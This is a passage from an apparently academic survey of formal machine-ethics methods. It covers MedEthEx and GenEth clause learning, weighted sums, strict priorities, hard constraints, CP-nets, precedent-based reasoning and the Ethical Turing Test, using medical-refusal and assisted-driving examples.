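The proof depends on the autonomy codes, which are −1 for trying again, 1 for accepting a doubtful refusal and 2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. The definitions of the codes justify their order but not the distances between them. In a new calculation from the published numbers, changing the last code from 2 to 9 preserves the order but increases accepting's lead on autonomy from 3 to 10 when the refusal is fully autonomous. The lead remains 2 when the refusal is doubtful.

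Now give non-maleficence a weight of 1.1, beneficence 0.7 and autonomy 1. Trying again has the following weighted lead on the first two duties:

| | No benefit | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preventable harm | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Some preventable harm | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Severe preventable harm | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

If the refusal is fully autonomous, every entry is below 10, so the clinician should accept in all nine cases. If it is not, only 0 and 1.4 are below 2, so the clinician should accept in those two cases and try again in the other seven. MedEthEx's learned principle gives the same 18 verdicts.

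Any code above 5 would work in place of 9, given suitable weights. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, some preventable harm is enough to justify trying again, so n must exceed a. A significant benefit is also enough, so b must exceed a/2. Severe harm and a significant benefit together then weigh 4n + 4b, which is more than 6a. A fully autonomous refusal must outweigh both together, so its code must be more than 6 above the −1 for trying again, which means it must be above 5.

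The four cases therefore rule out weights only if the published codes are right. Coding full autonomy as 9 makes the step from a doubtful decision to a fully autonomous one four times as large as the step from trying again to following a doubtful decision. That is a strong moral claim, supported only by the verdicts themselves. But the original code of 2 makes the first step half as large as the second, and the paper gives no evidence for that either. Anyone using a weighted sum should fit the codes and the weights together.

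### When an additive score exists

The theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, provides a general way to do this. It starts from an ordering of combinations of feature levels, without any codes. It can be used to determine whether each level of each feature can be given a number so that the sums reproduce the ordering.

The main condition is independence, which means that how two levels of one feature compare must not depend on the levels of the others. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states it for two factors, where a and b are levels of the first and c and d are levels of the second. The combination (a, c) must rank at least as high as (b, c) exactly when (a, d) ranks at least as high as (b, d). Every level of one factor must also be able to occur with every level of the other, or the condition may hold only trivially.

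Multi-attribute utility theory applies the same idea to practical choices between options that differ in several ways, such as cost and safety. When outcomes are uncertain, an additive score requires a stronger condition. The decision-maker's preferences must depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, not on which levels occur together.

With finitely many cases, independence is necessary for an additive score but may not be sufficient. If the dilemma always has the same two options, a designer can look for two lists of cases in which each level of each feature appears as often in one list as in the other, but the experts favour the first option throughout one list and the second option throughout the other. Any additive score gives the two lists the same total, so no choice of codes and weights can fit these opposite verdicts.

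One of Keeling's examples has this structure. Two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, control a bomb that could destroy all life on Earth. The bomb explodes if the switches are in opposite positions, and both are now up. A villain in each city plans to flip the switch there, unaware of the other villain. People should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do or neither does. The two cases where people should panic together contain one success and one failure for each villain, and so do the other two cases. Any additive score therefore gives both pairs the same total, so it cannot separate the cases where people should panic from the others. MedEthEx's 18 verdicts contain no such pair of lists, since the recoded weights fit them all.

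### Do moral reasons add up?

Philosophers disagree about whether moral reasons are independent in this way. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticised the assumption that they are. Philosophers rely on it when they compare two cases that differ in a single factor, such as killing someone and letting someone die from the same motive. If one case seems worse, they conclude that the factor matters in general. But that conclusion follows only if the factor contributes the same amount in every case.

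Self-defence is a possible counterexample to additivity. Killing a bystander seems much worse than letting one die. But if an attacker is about to kill a woman, it seems no worse for her to push him into a pit than to let him walk into it. A fixed penalty for killing would make pushing him worse, whereas self-defence seems to multiply the penalty by zero. A defender of additivity can reply that the penalty is still there and self-defence merely outweighs it. The dispute then depends on whether pushing him is even slightly worse, and people's intuitions about that may not be clear enough to settle it.

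Another reply is to describe the reasons differently. Keeling notes that in the bomb example, the real reason to panic may be that the bomb will explode, rather than that a villain got past the guards. An additive score can include that single fact without difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and holds that values should be described so that they add up. For example, happiness seems to make things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. Schwarz would say that the virtuous person's happiness is good because she has what she deserves, and the vicious person's is worse because he doesn't. If desert is what matters here, the values can be added.

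A designer can use this reply, but then a program with the feature "unjustified killing" can add only after someone has judged, when encoding the case, which killings are unjustified. The reply also makes additivity very hard to refute, so a weighted sum that works after enough redescription is poor evidence that moral reasons combine by addition.

Keeling thinks the additive model fails even in ordinary cases. He codes a factor as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and the model recommends acting based on how the weighted sum compares with zero. A shopper who still needs baked beans and a purple scarf should enter a shop if it sells either. Someone who wants a plant that flowers in summer and needs little water should buy one only if it does both. The two factors must have equal weights in each case, so the sum is 0 when only one is present. The shopper should act at 0 and the plant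 buyer should not, so the two cases require different thresholds.

Adding a constant to the sum would fit both cases. Keeling rejects this as an account of how reasons work, but a programmer can still do it. The recoded MedEthEx scores already contain something similar, because accepting always leads by at least 2 on autonomy and trying again has to overcome that lead.

### Clauses of lower bounds

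Clauses work here as they do in GenEth: x is preferable to y if, for at least one clause,

differential of x over y on duty i ≥ the clause's bound for duty i, for every duty i.

MedEthEx learned four clauses from its four cases and their reversals. A bound of −4 has no effect, because no differential can be lower.

| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | What it means in this dilemma |
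|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept a fully autonomous refusal, whatever harm or loss of benefit follows. |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Accept even a doubtful refusal if it leads to no preventable harm and costs at most some benefit. |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would prevent any harm. |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would bring a significant benefit. |

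In the chemotherapy case, trying again has differentials of (2, 2, −2) over accepting. These meet all three bounds of clause 3, so trying again is preferable. Accepting has differentials of (−2, −2, 2), which satisfy none of the clauses because autonomy is too low for clause 1 and non-maleficence or beneficence is too low for the others.

Anderson and colleagues summarise the principle as challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They think this supports Ross's view that non-maleficence carries more weight than beneficence, because any preventable harm is enough to justify trying again, while a benefit must be significant.

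Clauses can give a duty different force in different circumstances. Here autonomy is decisive when a decision is fully autonomous, but harm can override it when the decision's autonomy is in doubt. A weighted sum could achieve this only by raising the score for full autonomy, whereas the four clauses produce the same 18 verdicts whether that score is 2 or 9. A user can also look up which clause settled a case and dispute it.

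Clauses are a clumsy way to express a constant trade-off between duties. Suppose two duties have differentials from −4 to 4, and a gain on one makes up for an equal loss on the other. A weighted sum can express this with two equal weights, but a principle made of clauses needs nine clauses, with bounds of (−4, 4), (−3, 3) and so on to (4, −4), and more on a finer scale. With fewer clauses, the principle would treat some equal trades differently. The format also allows a principle to prefer each of two actions to the other, or to rank actions in a cycle, so a designer has to check for both.

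### Strict priority

A strict priority ranks the duties. It compares two actions on the highest duty on which they differ, and ignores every duty below that one:

x is preferable to y if x does better on the highest-ranking duty on which they differ.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use this rule in a proposal to make explicit moral properties part of an AI system's development. Their program, written in the language C, has a table of properties. Each property has a priority number and a test for whether an action violates it. The program computes

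V(x, p) = the number of properties at priority level p that action x violates.

One rule compares two actions' violation counts level by level, from the highest priority down, until the counts differ. The action with fewer violations at that level is preferred. In an illustrative ordering, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and commitments 30.

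Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, so it has one violation at level 100. Lying has none at that level and one at level 50. The counts first differ at level 100, so the program prefers the lie. The exception for lying to save a life follows from the ordering and needs no separate rule. The program's explanation can still list the lie as a violation of truthfulness, which fits Ross's view that an overridden duty does not disappear.

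Drechsler and Plump stress that priority 100 is not "twice as valuable" as priority 50. The numbers are only ordinal, so this rule avoids the problem that MedEthEx's autonomy codes cause for weights.

If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that the model does not determine an answer. Someone can then make the decision, add a property, or choose on non-moral grounds. Drechsler and Plump warn that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. But equal counts don't always mean two actions are morally alike. If truthfulness and privacy shared a level, a lie would count the same as a breach of privacy, because the program effectively gives all violations within a level equal weight.

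The main drawback of strict priority is that a trivial difference on a higher duty outweighs any difference on the duties below it. If non-maleficence comes first, a surgeon would have to refuse an operation that would transform a patient's life if it left a small scar and doing nothing left none. Drechsler and Plump reduce this problem by counting only "serious" harm and "substantial" danger to life. However, each action then either violates a property or doesn't, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a thousand. A danger just above the threshold also outweighs any number of lies, while one just below it is ignored. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a total priority order may be too rigid.

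A rule that ignores small differences on the higher duty can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose three actions score (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with the higher duty listed first, and the rule ignores differences of less than 2 on that duty. The first action then beats the second, and the second beats the third, both on the lower duty. But the third beats the first, because it scores 2 more on the higher duty.

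When degrees are whole numbers from −2 to 2, a weighted sum can reproduce strict priority. For three duties, weights of 25, 5 and 1 are enough. The two lower duties can add at most 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24 to the difference between two actions' scores, which is less than the 25 from a single step on the highest duty. A weighted sum cannot always match strict priority when the scales have no upper limit or the steps can be arbitrarily small.

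No strict ranking of MedEthEx's three duties fits its verdicts. In case 1 only autonomy favours the right action, so it would have to rank first, but that would give the wrong verdict in case 3, where autonomy favours the wrong action. Changing the codes would not help, because a strict ranking depends only on which action does better on each duty.

Changing the features does help. The following ranking of four yes-or-no properties, which is not in the published work, reproduces all 18 verdicts:

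1. Do not challenge a fully autonomous refusal.
2. Do not leave preventable harm to happen.
3. Do not forgo a significant benefit.
4. Do not go against the patient's wishes.

If a refusal is fully autonomous, the first property settles the case in favour of accepting it. If it is not, preventable harm favours trying again, as does a significant benefit when there is no such harm. If there is neither, the fourth property favours accepting the refusal.

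The recoded weights, the clauses and this ranking therefore agree on all 18 cases, but they can disagree on a new one. Suppose the patient's infection could spread to many other people, and the designer extends the harm scale so that trying again leads by 10 on non-maleficence. The refusal is fully autonomous and no other benefit is at stake. The weighted sum favours trying again, by 11 to 10, while the ranking still favours accepting the refusal. The clauses favour neither action, because clause 1 now fails its bound of −4, which had no effect on the old scale. Expert verdicts on the original dilemma give no reason to prefer any of these answers.

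### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes actions before any comparison takes place:

choose the best action among those that violate no hard constraint.

In Drechsler and Plump's example, non-discrimination is a hard property. One action uses a discriminatory criterion to avoid a minor inconvenience, and another causes the inconvenience without discriminating. The program rejects the first action, and would reject it no matter how much good it did.

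Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, suggest that constraints suit theories that classify actions as permissible, impermissible or obligatory. An action is permissible if it is one of several that satisfy all the constraints, impermissible if it violates any of them, and obligatory if it is the only one that satisfies them all. They admit that Kant's criteria are far from a list of forbidden combinations, and propose writing separate constraints for each domain.

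Hard constraints are appealing because no accumulation of benefits can override them. Many people want such a constraint against killing the innocent, at least until the stakes become extreme. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, points out that a constraint can have a finite threshold. A constraint against harming people might give way to prevent a nuclear war or, if the threshold is modest, to save five lives. Absolutists set the threshold at infinity. A clause can express a finite threshold by allowing an action to do worse on non-maleficence only if it saves at least a certain number of lives, but the designer then has to defend that number.

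Hard constraints also fail when every available action violates one, because the rule then has nothing left to choose from. When two actions both violate a hard property, Drechsler and Plump's published comparison code goes on to compare them on the ordinary priority levels, so one of them may still win. Drechsler and Plump say that the framework reports when no admissible action exists. Without that report, a user might take the winner to be acceptable.

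Strict priorities and hard constraints are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain, because almost any action has some small chance of violating the highest duty.

### Conditional preferences

Loreggia and colleagues also consider conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which represent preferences about one feature at a time with everything else held equal. A preference can depend on other features; in their example, someone prefers red wine to white if the meal includes meat. One outcome is better than another if a series of single-feature changes, each for the worse, leads from the first to the second. If no such series connects two outcomes, the network leaves them unranked.

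A CP-net needs no numbers, and it can let a feature count for an action in one context and against it in another, as Dancy says reasons do. For instance, it could rank accepting a refusal above trying again when the decision is fully autonomous, and below it when the decision is not. However, CP-nets cannot represent every ordering, and working out which of two options is better can take a lot of computation. Loreggia and colleagues note that this may be unacceptable when an agent must choose quickly between two catastrophic options.

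### What an ordering leaves out

In the chemotherapy case, MedEthEx ranks trying again above accepting. That ranking leaves open whether accepting would be wrong or merely second best. A separate rule is needed to determine which actions are permissible given the ordering. The simplest such rule permits only the best available options.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows how much this rule excludes. He represents a moral theory as a function that takes an agent and a set of options and returns the options that are right. He then proves that a theory amounts to choosing the best options on one complete ordering exactly when it meets three conditions:

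- Every agent who faces the same options has the same right options.
- At least one option is always right.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

Theories that permit less than the best option can break the third condition. Brown considers a theory that counts an option as right if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. Suppose the options have totals of 100, 80 and 120. The cut-off is 96, so 100 and 120 are right and 80 is wrong. Now replace the 120 with 60. The cut-off drops to 80, so 100 and 80 are both right. The option with 100 would have to rank above the option with 80 in the first situation and equal to it in the second.

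Theories with absolute prohibitions can break the second condition. If violating a right is always wrong and every option violates one, every option is wrong, but a complete ordering of them still has a best option. A program that reports only that option doesn't show that it is also forbidden. Brown finds such dilemmas implausible and considers it an advantage of consequentialism that it rules them out. A designer who agrees with him can treat the least bad option as permissible, while one who disagrees needs a program that can return an empty list of permissible options.

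The first condition rules out duties that concern the agent's own conduct. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who meets an army captain about to kill ten innocent people. The captain offers to spare the other nine if Jim kills one. A theory that forbids killing may require Jim to refuse, though the captain will then kill all ten. The same theory forbids the captain to kill them. A single ordering of the two outcomes can't give both verdicts, because it would have to rank the captain killing ten above Jim killing one for Jim, and below it for the captain.

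Manners cause a similar problem. Dietrich and List use Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who should not take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium one is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. The medium and small pieces would have to rank equally in the first situation but not in the second.

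Dietrich and List solve this by storing which properties matter in each context and how sets of those properties compare. Whether an option has a property can depend on the context, so the medium piece can be the "biggest piece on offer" at one table and not at another. Likewise, "a killing by the person choosing" applies to the ten deaths when the captain chooses and not when Jim does. An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every alternative. The comparison can leave some sets of properties unranked, even against themselves, so there may be no permissible option.

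This format can represent a very wide range of theories, including all the examples above. If any property were allowed, it could reproduce any set of verdicts, for instance by using the property of being one particular option in one particular context. Such properties would explain nothing, and Dietrich and List suggest excluding them.

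## Learning a principle from expert verdicts on pairs of actions

MedEthEx learned its four clauses by inductive logic programming, and GenEth learns its principles the same way. Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning. Given positive and negative examples of a relation, and any background knowledge the designer supplies, it searches for logical rules that fit the examples. The designer narrows the search by fixing the form of the rules. In GenEth the relation is "ethically preferable to", and every rule is a clause that sets lower bounds on differentials.

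### Raising the bounds

A principle covers a case if it returns true for that case's differentials. GenEth looks for a principle that covers every positive case, where the preferable action comes first, and no negative case. Anderson and Anderson describe the following procedure:

1. Swap the two actions in each positive case to get a negative case. This reverses the sign of every differential.
2. Start with one clause whose bounds all have their lowest possible value. It covers everything, so at this point the principle treats all actions as equally preferable.
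3. Raise the bounds step by step until the clause covers no negative case.
4. If the clause no longer covers some positive case, add another clause with the lowest bounds. Raise them until the new clause covers no negative case but covers at least one of the positive cases that remain.
5. Repeat step 4 until the clauses together cover every positive case.

When the ethicist enters a new case, GenEth goes back to the lowest bounds and runs the procedure on all the cases so far.

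In driving case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver in control. GenEth has three duties so far, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Differentials can range from −2 to 2, so the first clause is (−2, −2, −2). The two cases differ only on autonomy, so GenEth raises the lower bound for that duty by one step. The resulting clause, (−2, −2, −1), covers the positive case and excludes the negative one, so GenEth stops there.

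In case 2, the driver weaves in and out of the lane, and the car should take control. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2), with two negative cases to exclude. Raising the lane bound to −1 excludes the new one, and raising the autonomy bound to −1 excludes the old one. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), still covers case 1 but does not cover case 2, because its autonomy value is −2.

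GenEth therefore adds a second clause and raises its lane bound to 1, giving (−2, 1, −2). A lane bound of 0 would be too low, because the negative version of case 1 has a 0 there. The principle now prefers an action if

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1,

where each name stands for the first action's differential over the second on that duty.

Case 3, the drive to hospital, adds two duties but leaves the principle as it was, because the first clause already covers the positive case and neither clause covers the negative one. Case 4, the hay bale, does change it. The old principle would have left the driver in control, since that is better for autonomy and no worse for staying in lane. GenEth now needs three clauses:

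- lane ≥ 1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm prevention ≥ −3
- collision prevention ≥ 1

The bound of −3 is the smallest increase that excludes the negative version of case 4, which has −4 on harm prevention. Such a small increase can be risky. In case 6, which GenEth had not yet been given, a person is ahead and the driver has not braked. Leaving the driver in control has differentials of (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which meet the second clause, while taking control meets none of the three clauses, so the principle learned from four cases would have let the driver hit the person.

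### The final driving principle

From all six cases, GenEth learns five clauses.

| Clause | Bounds on the differentials | The first action is preferable if it | Training cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane ≥ 1 | is better at staying in lane | 2 |
| 2 | collision prevention ≥ 1 | is better at preventing a collision | 4 |
| 3 | harm prevention ≥ 1 | is better at preventing imminent harm to persons | 3, 4, 6 |
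| 4 | speed limit ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ −1 | is better at keeping to the speed limit and at most one step worse at preventing harm | 5 |
| 5 | lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed limit ≥ −1 and harm prevention ≥ −1 | is at most one step worse on each of these four duties | 1 |

The clauses are in the order Anderson and Anderson print them. In their text, they swap the last two when matching clauses to cases, assigning case 1 to clause 4 and case 5 to clause 5.

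Clause 4 shows how an exception can come from a single verdict. Taking control from the driver on the way to hospital has a differential of 2 on the speed limit and −2 on harm prevention. With only its speed bound, clause 4 would cover this action, which the ethicist rejected, but the bound on harm prevention excludes it. Anderson and Anderson paraphrase the result as a rule that the car should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

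### Complete and consistent

Anderson and Anderson call a principle complete if it covers all the positive cases and consistent if it covers none of the negative ones. Both properties are narrower than the completeness of a preference relation, which requires a comparison between every two actions. They also depend only on the training cases, so a GenEth principle can have both and still give a bad verdict on a new case, as the four-case principle did in the pedestrian case.

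The two properties don't determine a unique principle either. Clause 2 covers only case 4, which clause 3 also covers, so deleting clause 2 would still leave a complete and consistent principle. The shorter principle would have no clause that makes an action preferable simply because it is better at preventing a collision, and the six verdicts aren't enough to show whether that matters.

When several principles fit the training cases, GenEth chooses one that is no more specific than those cases require. Anderson and Anderson want the principle to be this general so that it can yield provisional judgements about cases nobody has entered. GenEth's interface also suggests what type of case might refine the principle further.

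### Why not a decision tree or a support vector machine?

Other learning methods could also fit six cases. Anderson and Anderson prefer inductive logic programming partly because statistical methods usually need many examples, and ethicists agree on few verdicts. Dyoub and colleagues also argue that inductive logic programming can generalise from a few examples because the designer's background knowledge guides the search. In GenEth, much of that guidance comes from the format. Once the designer decides that satisfying a duty more fully can only count in an action's favour, a single verdict has consequences for many other pairs.

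Anderson and Anderson also want the car's actions to be explainable. When the car takes control from a speeding driver, a user can look up clause 4 and the case behind it, in which a driver greatly exceeded the limit for no apparent reason. The user can then examine and dispute that case as a precedent for the car's action.

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary that may be curved, so it can capture relationships that a weighted sum misses. But users can learn almost nothing from it about why it gave a verdict. They can try to extract rules from it afterwards, though Anderson and Anderson note that these rules may overlap or leave gaps. Some extraction methods, they add, also require setting training cases aside, and six cases are too few to allow this.

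A decision tree, which sorts cases by testing their features in sequence, is easier to read. But Anderson and Anderson say that the rule from a tree trained on the driving cases was less clear than GenEth's principle and covered fewer cases outside the training set. They count GenEth's wider coverage as an advantage, but it is one only if the extra verdicts are right.

### Learning from precedent

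Judges in common-law countries also build general rules out of decisions on particular cases, and they do it more cautiously. They must keep new decisions consistent with earlier ones. The philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon developed a formal account of this requirement, the reason model. Canavotto, in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, defines its parts:

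- A *factor* is a relevant fact that always favours the same side.
- A *reason* is a set of factors favouring one side. It is at least as strong as another reason for that side if it includes all of the other's factors.
- A *decided case* records the factors that were present, the winning side, and the reason the court gave for its decision.

Each decided case creates a priority ordering over reasons. If U is a reason for the losing side and V is a reason for the winning side, then

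U < V if every factor in U was present in the case and V includes the court's whole stated reason.

The decision in a precedent shows that the stated reason outweighed all the losing side's factors, so any stronger reason for the winner would have outweighed them too. It doesn't show whether the stated reason would outweigh a factor that was absent. A precedent therefore binds a new case only if the new case contains the whole stated reason and has no factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked.

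*Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports that Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit are exploring the reason model as a way to give machines norms. Canavotto's abstract for a talk on this approach, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), describes building up norms in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". A robot childminder, for example, could acquire norms as people decided particular cases, so nobody would have to write a full code of conduct for it in advance.

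### One driving case, two methods

Case 5, the reckless driver, shows how much less the reason model infers from a verdict. The basic model has no degrees, so this new encoding uses two factors for speeding, "over the limit" and "far over the limit". Both favour taking control, and the driver's autonomy favours leaving the driver alone. If the ethicist's stated reason is both speeding factors together, the verdict creates this priority:

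{autonomy} < {over the limit, far over the limit}

The hospital driver in case 3 was over the limit, but less so. If the stated reason for leaving that driver alone is autonomy together with the harm it prevents, the verdict adds:

{over the limit} < {autonomy, prevents harm}

The table compares what these two precedents require in three new situations with the verdict of GenEth's final principle.

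| New situation | Precedents from cases 3 and 5 | GenEth's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Far over the limit for no reason, and drifting out of lane | Must take control | Take control |
| Slightly over the limit for no reason | Either decision allowed | Take control |
| Far over the limit on the way to hospital | Either decision allowed | Leave the driver in control |

The case for intervening is stronger with the first driver than with the reckless driver, so the precedent is binding. The second case lacks part of the reason that prevailed in the precedent. The third combines the reckless driver's speed with the hospital driver's emergency, and neither precedent shows which outweighs the other. GenEth decides the second case with clause 4, which requires only an improvement of at least one step on the speed limit. It decides the third with clause 3, which has no bound on speed.

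The stated reason for a verdict affects which other cases the verdict is a precedent for. If the ethicist's only stated reason for stopping the reckless driver had been that he was over the limit, the car would also have to take control from the driver who is slightly over. GenEth records the features, degrees and verdicts that ethicists provide, but not which features they thought sufficient.

GenEth's own format could be just as cautious. A designer could set each bound in a clause to the corresponding differential in a training case, which for case 5 gives (0, 0, −2, 4, 0). The clause would then apply only if the first action does at least as well on every duty as taking control did in that case. The published scales allow 18,225 combinations of the five differentials. By a new count, the cautious clause covers 375 of them and GenEth's clause 4 covers 5,400. Six cautious clauses, one for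 each training case, would also be complete and consistent, so completeness and consistency don't determine how broadly a program should generalise.

With only the first four cases, cautious clauses would have avoided the wrong verdict on the pedestrian, because they favour neither action there. But a car that does nothing when it has no verdict also leaves the driver in control, so the pedestrian is no safer. A designer who wants a cautious principle must also choose what the machine does when the principle gives no verdict, and in driving that choice could matter as much as the principle.

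### When the verdicts conflict

If two cases have the same encoding and opposite verdicts, no set of clauses can be both complete and consistent. GenEth's repairs, such as adding a feature or widening a scale, work well when the ethicist has overlooked something, but when two ethicists disagree, a new feature could hide the dispute without resolving it.

The original reason model had a similar difficulty. It permits a decision only if the whole set of cases stays consistent, so one existing contradiction would rule out every future decision. Canavotto studies a more tolerant rule, suggested by Horty, that rules out only decisions that add new contradictions.

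Her example uses abstract factors, but it can be restated with drivers. Suppose one ethicist takes control from a driver who is drifting out of lane and speeding, and gives the drifting as the reason. Another lets a drifting driver who is on the way to hospital keep control, and gives autonomy as the reason. The first ethicist has ranked drifting above autonomy, and the second has done the reverse. Now suppose a third driver is drifting, speeding and on the way to hospital.

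The third driver's case can still be decided either way, but some reasons can no longer justify the decision. Leaving this driver alone only because of autonomy would rank autonomy above drifting and speeding combined. That contradicts the first decision in a way that the second did not, since the second driver wasn't speeding. Leaving the driver alone because of autonomy and the hospital together creates no new contradiction, and neither does taking control because of drifting and speeding together. Canavotto proves that the tolerant rule always permits at least one decision, however inconsistent the earlier cases are.

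She also shows that a program can check the rule efficiently. With m factors on one side and n on the other, comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ comparisons, or about a million for ten factors on each side. Her method needs at most one comparison for each earlier case with the opposite outcome and two for each with the same outcome.

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit take a statistical approach to conflicting verdicts. They point out that inductive logic programming can't be used until someone has removed the inconsistencies from the data. They also call GenEth's representation "flat" because it treats all considerations as the same type. Their model separates reasons from facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel them. For example, a release from a promise cancels the promise's weight, which is the kind of context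 dependence Dancy's holism emphasises.

Their program takes this structure as given and estimates the weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters sets of weights, favouring those that reproduce the most verdicts. In one test with 50 considerations, they trained it on 200 artificial cases, each with a 40% chance of having its verdict replaced at random. It still predicted 91% to 95% of the verdicts on other cases, depending on the formula for combining considerations. Equal weights, with no training, predicted 62% to 73%.

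Random errors tend to cancel out, however. Ethicists who share a theory would probably differ from their colleagues in the same direction each time, so the algorithm could learn their theory as part of the weights. Alcaraz and colleagues leave open how consistent experts' verdicts would be. Their program produces weights rather than the readable clauses that GenEth provides.

### Whose verdicts count

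Anderson and Anderson want a machine's principles to come from a consensus of ethicists. They argue that most ethicists agree on the relevant features and the right action in many particular cases, and they offer this as a reply to the claim that value judgements are always relative to a society or an individual. They expect agreement in many of the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work, partly because people may find it easier to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make the decision.

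*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects several researchers' replies to critics of machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson's reply recommends keeping humans in the loop when there is no agreement on the ethics. They also say that the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should ultimately fall on the people who designed and built it, which gives designers a reason to care about where the expert verdicts came from.

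This policy suits a medical adviser, which can wait while a clinician thinks, but it is harder to apply to a car. In the same collection, Ben Byford argues that people often cannot react fast enough to take over, and that it may be safer for some autonomous vehicles never to hand control to the occupant. In the driving dilemma, declining to decide also amounts to choosing one of the two options, "leave the driver in control". For fast-moving machines, the policy is more useful for deciding which machines to build.

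The ethicists may all accept the verdicts on the six driving cases and still disagree about whether to stop the driver who is slightly over the limit, as GenEth's principle would require. The program can't detect that disagreement, because differentials don't record which comparisons are controversial. A designer could let the program apply the principle without review only where cautious clauses give the same verdict, and send the other cases to ethicists.

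The precedent model needs less initial agreement. Each decision-maker must respect earlier decisions but may settle open questions as they see fit, so a shared ordering can grow without a vote on every case. However, this gives early decision-makers more influence. If the first ethicist to see a driver slightly over the limit decides to leave him alone to respect his autonomy, that verdict binds later ethicists in every case where no factor favours intervention more strongly. GenEth's users, by contrast, can edit or delete a case and run the learner again.

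## Checking a learned principle for ties, cycles and missing cases

A GenEth principle reproduces the verdicts it was trained on, but that alone is little evidence about its verdicts on other cases. Anderson and Anderson looked for further evidence with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which an ethicist and the machine are given the same dilemmas. The machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

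### The Ethical Turing Test

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were training cases. The driving questions, for example, repeated the six cases GenEth had learned from and added two new ones. In one, the driver is mildly over the speed limit. The other is a version of the hay bale case that doesn't mention a vehicle behind.

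Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. One was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four differed from the program on three, three, four and seven questions, so 95 of their 112 answers (85%) matched.

On every question, the program chose the same answer as most of the five ethicists, so 88% was the highest possible score. The other 12% comes entirely from the ethicists' disagreements with one another. Anderson and Anderson expect a better result if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. But pointing the ethicists towards the program's own features would also make the test worse at revealing a feature that the program lacks.

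Anderson and Anderson take the majorities as evidence of a consensus, but the published totals show that some were thin. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six questions. Most of the outside ethicists agreed with the program on the other 22 of the 28 questions. The most contested domain was the refusal of treatment, where Anderson and Anderson think an autonomous system is less likely to be used anyway.

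Agreement on the training questions measures whether other ethicists accept the verdicts GenEth started from, not whether it generalised well. Only 11 questions were new, and overall agreement could still have been 88% with only 69% agreement on those.

A test like this also looks at one pair of actions at a time, so ethicists could accept each of three verdicts without noticing that together they form a cycle. Dennis and Fisher (2018) warn in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that programmers may implement complex sets of ethical rules wrongly, or that the rules may fail to express people's values. A designer can look for some errors of the second kind by examining the clauses. The checks that follow are new calculations from published bounds.

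### What counts as a tie

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe an eldercare robot that uses a principle of GenEth's type to sort six possible actions. They read a clause as showing that the first action is preferable *or equal* to the second. If one clause holds for the first action over the second and another holds for the second over the first, the two actions are tied and neither is preferable. The same clause can also hold in both directions, and it makes sense to count this as a tie too.

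Two actions can tie because they are equally good or because nobody gave the program a case that would have separated them. Liao and colleagues say that in a tie there is no ethical justification for choosing one action over the other, which would be true in the first situation but not necessarily in the second.

### A conflict that no training case contained

Suppose a person is in the road and the car can avoid hitting them only by leaving its lane. Staying in the lane scores +1 on lane-keeping and −2 on preventing harm. Leaving the lane scores −1 on lane-keeping and +2 on preventing harm. Both actions score the same on the other three duties.

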